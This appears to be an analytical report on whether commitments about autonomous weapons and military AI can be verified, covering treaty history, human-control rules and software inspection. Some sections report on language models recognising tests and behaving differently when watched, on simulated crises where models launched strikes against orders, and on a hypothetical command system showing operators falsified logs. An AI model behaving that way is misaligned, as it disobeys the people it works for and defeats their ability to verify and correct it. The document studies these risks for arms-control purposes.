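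If a treaty repeated the September elements word for word, outsiders would have no more evidence of compliance than they have now, because making a rule legally binding does not make a breach easier to see. A treaty would still give states firmer grounds for complaint, and it might change how armies buy these weapons and train with them.

### Promises outside the convention

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not Russia or China. The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states say they will conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, train personnel, test systems rigorously, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

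Some of the declaration's commitments are quite concrete. Engineers can demonstrate that an operator can switch a weapon off, and a test programme produces records. But the declaration provides for audits by a state's own defence personnel, not by other states. Outsiders can mostly check only whether a government has published a policy, and a careless ministry could publish much the same policy as a careful one.

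The first version of the declaration, in February 2023, also committed states to keeping human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version states endorsed that November left this out. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

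This was a political statement by two leaders, with no procedure for checking it. It clearly rules out a machine that could launch nuclear missiles on its own authority. Whether such a machine exists is a question of fact, so this part of the commitment can be tested in principle, but the evidence is in launch procedures and command software, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. The statement also does not cover the advice that reaches the president. If software detected an attack, recommended a response and left the president four minutes to agree, a human would still have made the decision.

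In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Diplomats can easily establish whether talks take place. An incident channel is harder to judge unless the two governments specify which incidents they must report and how quickly. Even then, a lack of reports could mean that no incidents had occurred or that one side had withheld them.

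| Commitment | Whom it binds | What it requires or forbids | Evidence that would differ | Who may collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW review conference mandate, November 2026 | The 128 parties, through their expert group | Develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form | Meetings, drafts, a recommendation | Anyone, except in closed sessions |
| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | Nobody legally; 163 states backed the call | Negotiate an instrument | Votes, proposals, speeches | Anyone, except in closed sessions |
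| Experts' elements, September 2026 | Nobody beyond existing law | Use autonomous weapons only within humanitarian law, under control and human judgment | Weapon settings, test results, records of attacks | Each state, about its own forces |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states, politically | Review, oversee and test military AI, and be able to switch it off | Published policies, test and audit files | Anyone for the policies, each state for its own files |
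| US-Chinese nuclear statement, November 2024 | The United States and China, politically | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Launch procedures and command software | Each state, about itself |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China, politically | Hold talks and maintain an incident channel | Meetings held, messages sent | The two governments |

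The last column lists only access that the commitments allow. Intelligence agencies will look for evidence without that permission, and armies can take apart crashed or captured enemy drones. The United States and Russia agreed under New START to make such monitoring easier, but no state has done so for AI.

### What states mean by human control

Almost every government agrees that humans should remain in control of weapons, but the agreement depends on leaving "control" vague. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute article, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". US policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research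 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that this policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

By September the experts had settled on "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had urged them to put "human" before both nouns. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Italy said humans could exercise it directly or indirectly, and Türkiye said the phrase did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On these readings, both an officer who approves each shot and one who set the weapon's parameters the day before are in control.

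The experts had tried to be more specific. In a 1 September statement, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch listed four components of human control in the draft then under discussion. A responsible chain of command would ensure that a human could assess legal compliance. Commanders would restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the target and mission parameters, and someone would have to be able to deactivate the weapon.

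An inspector could test most of these commitments, for example by running a trial to see whether a deactivation switch works. Limits on area and duration appear in the mission settings, and engineers can check whether the software is able to alter them. The first component is harder to test because, although the chain of command is documented, an inspector cannot directly observe a person's assessment. After the text was adopted, Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, which would have helped an inspector most.

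### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Many warships carry a fast-firing gun as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun fires without human approval when its radar detects an incoming missile, because the missile may be only seconds away.

The gun is an autonomous weapon under the September elements. Before the experts adopted them, the chair recorded the understanding that they describe these weapons by capability: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The gun therefore qualifies even though its purpose is defensive and it destroys objects instead of killing people. It also qualifies even though the crew has decided in advance that it may fire at fast incoming objects, because incoming missiles are a class of targets from which the gun makes its own choice. The chair distinguished such a class from a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the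 personnel have identified themselves.

Whether the crew may use the ship's gun in automatic mode depends on how the rule about control is worded. If a person had to approve each engagement, every automatic shot would be a breach. If the rule instead limited the types of target, the area and the duration, the crew would probably comply, since the gun fires only at things approaching the ship and the crew can switch it off when the danger has passed. The gun's mode setting and firing log would show whether the crew had complied with either rule.

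A rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment is much harder to test against conduct. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of a defensive counter-drone system, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) over a city. That seems sensible, but an inspector with a complete firing log would still need someone to decide how much human judgment was appropriate in the circumstances.

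The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly looks more promising, because the target settings are part of the system. But negotiators would have to decide whether a crewed aircraft counts as an object or a person.

### Twenty seconds to approve a target

In the second case, software selects targets and an operator approves each one within seconds. The Lieber Institute article cites accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza from October 2023. It reportedly produced tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators sometimes spent only about twenty seconds on each. The Israeli military has said that such systems only assist analysts, who must examine targets independently.

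If an operator must approve a strike, the weapon probably falls outside the December draft's description of an autonomous weapon. The draft describes a weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, and pressing a button to approve a strike is an intervention, however brief. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a wider definition that covers the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This definition would bring much more targeting software under the rules, but they would still need to specify what the operator must do.

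The computer may have recorded when the target appeared and when the operator approved it. If the rule set a minimum review time, or required the operator to open certain evidence first, this record could show a breach. The terms "context-appropriate", "appropriate" and "good faith" give no figure to compare with the twenty seconds the operator took. Good faith is especially hard to test, because a conscientious operator and an indifferent one may approve the same target after the same number of seconds.

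The record has some value even under a vague rule. Accounts of Lavender include a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Suppose that errors occur independently at that rate and an operator approves 100 targets in a row. The chance that none of them was a mistake is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. The operator has almost certainly missed errors, and an investigator would have good reason to doubt that the review was effective. The approvals might still not breach the rule, because a careful operator could miss errors if the screen did not show the necessary information.

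A minimum review time would catch the fastest approvals and force an army to employ more reviewers. But it would not show that anyone had exercised judgment, because an operator can let the time pass without reading anything.

### A drone with an unused autonomous mode

The third case is a remotely piloted drone. A pilot chooses every target and fires every weapon, but the drone also has software that could do both. The air force says it has never switched this software on.

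On the chair's reading of the September elements, the drone fits the description because it can attack autonomously. He recorded that the experts had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. This choice helps inspectors because they can examine the machine for an autonomous mode, whereas they would have to rely largely on the owner's word about its purpose.

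But the main prohibitions in the December draft concern use, and the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling has been removed. The air force may therefore keep the mode installed without committing a breach, even though the mode falls within the description. The air force should also easily satisfy the requirement of control while a human pilot makes every decision.

If a commitment banned possession of the autonomous mode, the drone would violate it even in its hangar, and an inspector with access to the software could look for the mode. Türkiye's statement about source code suggests how some governments would respond to a request for that access. If the commitment banned only use of the mode, inspecting the drone in its hangar would reveal little, because the drone would be legal with or without it. The evidence would have to come from individual attacks, but a strike by the pilot and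 a strike by the software could look identical from the ground, and A News notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved.

A ban on possession would also be hard to verify in practice, because a technician could delete the autonomous mode before the inspectors arrived and reinstall it after they left. Hiding a missile is harder, because removing it from a base takes lorries and leaves an empty launcher.

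## What verification means for software that makes decisions

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and permitted another, the SS-25. Inspectors could tell which one was inside a closed launch canister by counting neutrons outside it. A drone that a pilot controls and a drone that attacks by itself may differ only in their software, which gives off nothing that an inspector could count. Before governments can ask whether a commitment about such drones is verifiable, they have to decide what they need to know about the software.

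### One warhead or three

The SS-20 carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 km. The SS-25 carried one warhead and could fly 10,500 km, which put it outside the treaty's upper limit of 5,500 km. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet Union planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases to the SS-25. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on its launcher, and American negotiators feared that a canister might hide an SS-20.

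The nuclear material in a warhead emits fast neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of the missile's canister. The treaty text (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*) limited inspectors at a base to examining a canister from outside, but allowed them to use radiation detectors. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases, one for each type of missile, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the data. Later inspectors measured each canister at a converted base and compared the result with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, the missile did not count as a banned one; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

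A margin of 50 per cent was workable because the difference inspectors were looking for was large. If three similar warheads emit about three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20's neutron count would be about 200 per cent above the SS-25 benchmark. But the detector could only count neutrons, so an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed. The random opening gave some protection against that.

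Later accounts of the case differ. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the two missiles "externally identical". Help Net Security's summary of that paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, says they shared an identical first stage. The treaty itself describes only a single stage as "outwardly similar". It also let inspectors at the missile factory gate look inside canisters eight times a year and measure the length and diameter of the stages, to make sure that the missile was not a banned type. Those measurements would have been pointless if the missiles had been the same size. At a base, the two were hard to tell apart because the canister hid them.

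The neutron count revealed little about the design of the warheads, and the hosts could watch the whole procedure. But according to the conference paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, the count was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components. Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, had designed the equipment. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used it under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

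### The same drone with a different file

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann points out that inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and he does not expect those countries to give them up soon. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he therefore considers a narrower ban on drones that select and attack targets without human involvement. A permitted drone and a forbidden one could then be physically identical and differ only in their control software.

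Altmann thinks armed forces would find an inspection of a drone's software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found no code for autonomous attack, the owner could quickly upload a version that had it. He concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an inspected drone could not attack autonomously.

A government can keep a forbidden program on a memory card a thousand kilometres from the nearest drone and copy it to the whole fleet in an evening. This undermines the reasoning behind random inspections. Inspecting ten missiles a year gives a fair chance of catching a state that has altered a tenth of them, but inspecting a random sample of unaltered drones today cannot show whether the state will alter the whole fleet tomorrow.

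The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, describes arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". The commission saw no feasible way for states to show one another whether a weapon was autonomous or had a particular capability. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states were unlikely to agree because revealing the code would endanger the security of their systems.

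The commission also opposed a global ban because states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and because it expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. But it asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for ways to give other countries confidence that an AI-enabled weapon was working as intended, without revealing sensitive details of its operation. For example, a weapon might produce records that others could authenticate, and inspectors could spot-check these through challenge inspections if they suspected a breach. The commission's request counts against the suspicion that it was using supposed unverifiability as a pretext, as Altmann warns governments have sometimes done to reject arms control they did not want.

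### Four different claims

The commission's judgement concerns whether a weapon is autonomous, which depends on what its software could do, while its recommendation concerns records of operation, which show what the weapon did. People use "verifying an AI system" to mean checking either of these, and to mean at least two other things.

An identity claim is about which program is installed. A capability claim is about what that program could do, including things it has never done. A control claim is about whether a person or the program makes a particular decision, such as whether to attack. A history claim is about what the system did, when and where.

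| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Commitments that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A comparison of the installed program with a reference copy | Duties to review, test or approve a version before use |
| Capability | Tests, reading the code, mathematical proofs, study of a model's internal workings | Bans on possessing an autonomous mode; requirements that operators can switch a weapon off |
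| Control | The connection between an operator's order and the trigger; records of who gave orders and when | A rule that a person must order each attack; the US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons |
| History | Firing logs, sensor recordings, wreckage, witnesses | Limits on targets, area and duration; duties to report incidents |

Evidence for one claim about a program may not help verify another. Suppose inspectors could use existing technical methods for establishing a program's identity to prove that a drone contained exactly the program its owner had declared. That proof would not show whether the program could attack by itself. Engineers might learn a good deal about a program's capabilities by testing it thoroughly in a laboratory, but their results would be useless to an inspector who did not know whether the same program was in the drone.

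Establishing what a weapon did is also different from establishing who or what controlled it. A log might prove that a drone fired at a particular lorry at 14:06 without showing whether a pilot or the software chose the lorry. And a drone capable of full autonomy may spend its entire service under human control.

Most commitments require more than one kind of evidence. A legal review before use requires evidence of capability, because lawyers want to know what the weapon will do in likely circumstances. An outsider relying on the review also needs evidence of identity, showing that the version in service is the one that was reviewed. A ban on possessing an autonomous mode requires both kinds of evidence for every drone on every day, which is why the commission and Altmann are so pessimistic about it. A rule that a person must order each attack requires evidence about control and history,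 and inspectors could check it without a full account of the software's capabilities.

The rule on targets, area and duration is somewhere in between. It covers how a weapon is used, so records of what happened can establish whether the weapon stayed within its limits on a particular day. Before the weapon has flown, however, a commander can rely only on its settings and on tests of whether the software follows them.

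### What a clean test record can support

Engineers usually learn what a system can do by testing it. They run many trials, count the failures and estimate how often the system would fail in use. A failure might be an attack outside the permitted area or an attack without an order. One such failure proves that the system can do what is forbidden, while any number of trials without a failure supports only an upper limit on how often it does so.

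If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a record of no failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

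The confidence figure describes how reliable the method is. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still complete 3,000 trials without failing about 5 per cent of the time, and a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 74 per cent of the time. If the engineers had seen one failure in the 3,000 trials, the limit would have risen to about 1 in 630.

A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. An army that launched 20,000 attacks with a system at that limit should expect about 20 failures. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the engineers would need 300,000 trials without a failure, and they would have to start again after any software update that might affect the result. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but then the conclusion depends on how good the simulator is.

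The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Trials without failures over open desert are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a city at dusk. Testing 3,000 small variations on ten scenes also provides less evidence than testing 3,000 different scenes, because a system that succeeds or fails in one variation will probably do the same in other variations of that scene. In war, the enemy also creates situations that the engineers did not think of.

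Even a perfect sample of realistic scenes would be of little value if the system behaved differently in tests than in use. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival has written its program to behave well only in tests. Such a program would pass all 3,000 trials. If a compliant program would never fail either, a perfect record would leave the government's estimate at 10 per cent. If a compliant program would fail about once in 10,000 trials, a perfect record should raise the estimate to about 13 per cent.

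### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. American regulators relied on laboratory tests in which the driven wheels turned on rollers and the car followed a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation describing how the software detected these tests. It used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

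Regulators could have repeated the standard test any number of times without discovering this. The evidence came from West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. In 2013 they put portable exhaust analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the nitrogen oxide limit on the test rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

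The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

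The researchers could find out that the cars broke the rule without understanding the software, because the rule was about exhaust and they could measure exhaust while the cars were in use. Computer scientists later found the relevant code in the engine controllers, but by then they knew it existed. An inspector reading the same code in 2012 might well have missed a few conditions on steering and speed among thousands of settings.

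Weapons offer fewer opportunities for this kind of check. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's consent to measure emissions on the road, because any owner could lend them a car and every journey produced exhaust. Attacks are rarer and happen where outsiders cannot follow, and the explosion and wreckage may not show whether a person gave the order. The nearest equivalent of the road measurement would be a trustworthy record made during real attacks, which an army would have to agree to keep.

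### How often AI models recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but large AI models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have measured it since 2025.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of conversations and computer tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The collection had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89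 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's.

Li and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Needham and others in 2025, that tested nine models. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where it acted on its own over several steps. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their scores does not show a trend.

These are probably upper limits, because the researchers asked the question directly, and a model that can answer when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models' answers were honest. They took their examples of real use from public collections, which may not match what any company's customers do.

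Studies of how often models mention being tested, unprompted, in their written reasoning have found very different rates. In 2025 the research group Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rate in its own tests as extremely low and adds that such counts are a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

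It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting findings. In one experiment, adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on models with public weights, the same kind of change had at most small effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue a formal assessment of one model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

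These figures are all for language models. They are weak evidence about the image recognition program in a drone, which is usually much smaller and has no written reasoning to examine. They are more relevant to planning and command software. Help Net Security lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta to put advanced models into military tools. A government that wanted assurance about such a tool could not rely on a clean test record as much as it could for a fuse or a parachute.

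### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification mathematically proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just a tested sample. The proof depends on the specification and on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the processor that runs it and the sensors that supply its data.

A drone might have a small controller between its main computer and its weapon. The specification allows the controller to release the weapon only if a valid order has arrived, the drone is inside the permitted area, the time limit has not passed and the operator has not pressed abort. These four yes-or-no inputs have 16 possible combinations, and a computer can check them all. Real controllers also have memory and clocks, which multiply the cases, but engineers have well-established methods for dealing with them.

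Larger programs take a great deal of work to verify. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000. The researchers still had to assume that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which turns written code into machine instructions, introduced no errors.

These methods work poorly on large neural networks. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training on data sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. In 2017 researchers at Stanford studied networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with only 300 such units. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a proof might have to check as many as 2 to the power of 300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. The researchers found a way to rule out most of these without examining them individually.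 They proved, for example, that most of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching, but some of their proofs ran out of time. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as that a slight change in an image's brightness will not change the label the network gives it. The largest language models whose sizes are public have more than a trillion weights.

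The other difficulty is writing the specification, which faster computers would not solve. The positions and speeds of aircraft are numbers, so "close ahead and approaching" is easy to define, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a civilian in terms of the pixels in a camera image. Without one, an engineer cannot state, let alone prove, the theorem that a targeting network never selects civilians. A specification based on the law of war would also have to define terms such as "excessive" harm, on which experienced lawyers disagree.

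A designer can avoid part of this problem by surrounding an unverified network with a small verified controller. The network may suggest any target, but the controller will not release the weapon without an order. The proof then supports a claim about control without anyone having to understand the network. It assumes that the weapon can be triggered only through the controller, which an inspector would have to confirm in the wiring as well as the software. The proof also does not establish who sent the order. The controller can check that a message carries a valid authorization code, but not whether it came from the operator or another program.

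### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a neural network is doing from its internal activity as well as its answers. If their methods worked well enough, an inspector might be able to use them to predict a model's decisions and would have less need for tests or proofs.

Researchers in 2026 can do some of this. Li and colleagues report that simple statistical tools can find a signal that separates tests from real use in the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a large model with public weights. Other researchers have changed such signals and found that the models' behaviour changed too, which suggests that the signals help produce the behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted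 its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This is a little like making Volkswagen's software run its road settings in the laboratory.

This was a favourable case, because the researchers had put the difference there themselves. An arms inspector would not know what form the thing they were looking for took, though the owner would. A positive finding might still be strong evidence. If an inspector found a signal for tests and the model attacked more freely once it was suppressed, the owner would need to explain why. If the inspector found nothing, either the model had no such signal or the method had missed it, and researchers cannot yet say how often their methods miss things. Interpretability also has no agreed benchmark for dangerous behaviour, whereas the inspector in the INF case had an agreed benchmark and a margin of 50 per cent.

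Interpretability also requires access to the model's weights, which are at least as sensitive as the source code that NSCAI thought states would refuse to show. Companies do not give outsiders this access to their most advanced models, so Li and colleagues designed their measurements to work without it. A state would probably guard the weights of a military model even more closely.

### Can anyone check a system they do not understand?

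Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, are pessimistic about verifying AI. They argue that past verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently against objective standards. AI has no comparable measurement that could detect a harmful outcome before it occurs, they say, and interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

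They support this with experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In one, all five models escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly. In another, which used 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Fujimoto and Benz say that if two nations signed an agreement and each then let such a model help with its decisions, neither could tell whether the other's model would deceive its own commanders and attack. They argue that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced in that situation.

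Simulated crises are weak evidence about real command systems, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. But the argument does not depend much on the exact rates. It requires only that nobody can inspect a large model and confidently predict what it will do in a future crisis, and the evidence from testing, proof and interpretability supports that claim.

Many commitments can be verified without knowing everything the software could do. Altmann proposes a rule that a responsible person must control each attack, with secure records that let an international body check past attacks, instead of trying to confirm in advance what a drone could do. Inspectors would look at what the operator saw, what order the operator gave and when the weapon fired. They would not need to understand the network that recognised the target. Altmann claims this would give "an adequate degree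 of certainty", but concedes that the scheme still needs development and testing and that researchers have yet to study systematically how a state might cheat.

Fujimoto and Benz give an example that seems to count against relying on records. They imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect logs, with authentication codes and confirmations from an ally, while its internal reasoning disregards the ally and moves towards recommending a first strike. The logs are misleading because the system presenting them is the one the operators need to check. A record is better evidence if it comes from equipment that the model cannot alter, such as a camera on the console or a separate recorder on the weapon. The example is therefore a stronger argument for keeping the recorder separate from the model than against records in general.

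The US-Chinese statement of 2024 does not cover the advice that leaders receive, and records of control cannot show whether that advice was sound. If a general ordered a strike because of a model's false assessment, every record would correctly show a human decision. Judging the advice requires assessing the model's capability, which brings back all the difficulties of testing.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Fujimoto and Benz suggest, somewhat to their own surprise, that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because fully autonomous systems could be more dangerous than hostile people. They also recommend research on limiting the computing power used for military AI, since others can measure computing power. Neither proposal requires inspectors to predict what a model will do.

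Their pessimism is most convincing for commitments about a model's future conduct, such as a promise that a command system will never recommend a first strike. No government could currently verify that promise, however much access it had. For a commitment that a person must order each attack, the difficulty lies more in getting armies to keep honest records and hand them over. Commitments that depend on a review, a test or a proof also still face the older problem of identity. Each of these applies to one version of a program, and an inspector standing beside a drone has to find out which version is installed.

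## Inspecting a weapon's software before it is used

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that a drone's owner give inspectors access only to the part of the software that releases weapons. Inspectors would check whether anything except a person could send that part an order to fire.

Under the proposal, inspectors can examine a weapon's subsystems separately. A drone has subsystems for sensing, navigation, communication, targeting and firing, and each usually has its own software. Mittelsteadt compares this to an iPhone, which contains Siri, an AI program, as well as a flashlight program that does not use AI. Apple would presumably rather show an inspector the flashlight program than the whole operating system.

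A narrow inspection also doesn't require inspectors to understand how a trained model works, because they examine only what the model is connected to.

### Tracing an order to fire

If a rule requires a person to order each attack by an armed drone, the governments first agree which parts of the drone carry out the function that the rule covers. In this case, those parts are the circuits and software that release a missile. These parts become the verification zone, which the owner opens to inspectors. The owner may keep everything else closed, including the operating system, the fuel management and the target recognition software. Mittelsteadt calls these closed parts quarantine zones. Inspectors assume that any of them may contain AI, whatever the owner says.

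The inspectors then read the code in the verification zone to check that it contains no AI. They list every route by which an instruction can reach the zone, whether along a wire or from another program, and follow each route back to its source. The drone fails if any route starts in a closed part, because AI could be sending the instruction. It passes if every route leads back through open parts to a person.

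Mittelsteadt suggests keeping the number of routes small with a checkpoint, a short program that accepts firing orders only from a named human source, such as one operator's console, and discards all others. The checkpoint is much like the small verified controller that designers could put between a neural network and a weapon. Designers can also separate parts physically, since a targeting computer can't operate a release mechanism it isn't connected to.

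| Layout | How a firing order can travel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | From the console, through open parts, to a checkpoint that accepts orders from that console alone | Pass |
| Relay | From the console to a closed mission computer, which then sends its own order to the checkpoint | Fail, because the mission computer could send an order without the operator |
| Second route | As in the first layout, but a wire also runs from a closed targeting computer to the release mechanism | Fail, because the wire bypasses the checkpoint |
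| Mixed control | Closed software may send target coordinates, but only the console may send the order to fire | Pass, if the rule concerns only who gives the order |

The first layout is harder to build than it looks, because the order travels by radio and the owner will probably want to keep the radio closed to inspectors. A digital signature could solve this problem. The console would attach a code computed from the order and a secret key, and the checkpoint would test the code. The radio could then carry orders but not forge them. A program on the ground that had the key could also sign orders, so inspectors would have to open part of the console too and trace the signature back to a physical switch.

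In the mixed arrangement, which Mittelsteadt calls a "centaur checkpoint", a person decides when to fire and software decides where. If the software could change the coordinates after the operator approved them, the attack could differ from the one the operator ordered. The checkpoint could prevent this by requiring the signed order to include the coordinates. A missile that can choose a new target after launch would need its own verification zone.

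Some rules would also need exceptions. ICRAC (2018), a group of academics who favour banning autonomous weapons, would let a defensive system fire automatically when people can't react in time. It thinks narrow, clearly defined exceptions would complicate an agreement without making verification especially difficult. On a ship's gun, for example, the checkpoint could accept automatic orders only while a switch in the control room was in the defensive position. Inspectors could test the switch, but they couldn't confirm that the crew would set it to that position only when necessary.

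### What the operator sees

Even in the first layout, closed software may influence the person who gives the order, because a target recognition program in a quarantine zone may control what appears on the operator's screen. If the program marks a bus as a missile launcher and the operator believes it, the checkpoint still receives a valid human order.

*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) describes automation bias, in which people rely on a program's output without questioning it, and notes that people may also reject an output just because it came from an algorithm. Automation bias is the greater worry here, especially when an operator has twenty seconds to approve a target.

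Opening the display software to inspection would help only a little, because the mistaken label comes from the recognition program behind it. A rule could require the operator to see the plain camera picture next to the labelled one, and inspectors could check that the plain picture reached the screen through parts open to inspection. This would give the operator some independent evidence, but inspecting the drone could not show whether the operator looked at it.

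The inspection therefore supports the narrow claim that closed software can't fire the weapon without a person's order. It works much better for checking compliance with a rule that a person must order each attack than with one that requires "appropriate" human judgment.

### Drones nobody designed for inspection

Mittelsteadt concedes that inspectors probably couldn't apply the scheme easily to current weapons. Those weapons have closely interconnected subsystems, and their designers had no reason to keep the firing software separate. Sending every order through one checkpoint might also slow the weapon down. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they build new systems, and points out that arms control has required slow physical changes before. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023.

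The comparison is fair about time, since destroying old shells took decades. It is less fair about what the army gives up, because the army didn't want most of the shells, and redesigning a new drone means accepting limits on a weapon it wants. As long as old and new drones served together, inspectors could draw conclusions about only part of the fleet.

Giving inspectors access also creates a cyber risk. An enemy who has studied the checkpoint knows which program to attack to block or forge a firing order. Good authentication depends on secret keys, not secret code, so showing inspectors the code should be less risky than it first appears. But programmers make mistakes, and a foreign inspector might find one before the owner does. Mittelsteadt asks states to weigh this risk against the security they would gain from the agreement. A state that expects to fight the inspectors' government may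 well decide the risk is too high.

### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt also proposes a method that doesn't require reading code. Inspectors would open the casing and look for AI chips, which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once, often with less precise numbers, and fetch data from memory quickly. The relevant chips are those that run a trained model, not the ones in data centres that train it. If the release subsystem had no AI chip and no connection to one, inspectors could presume that AI didn't control it.

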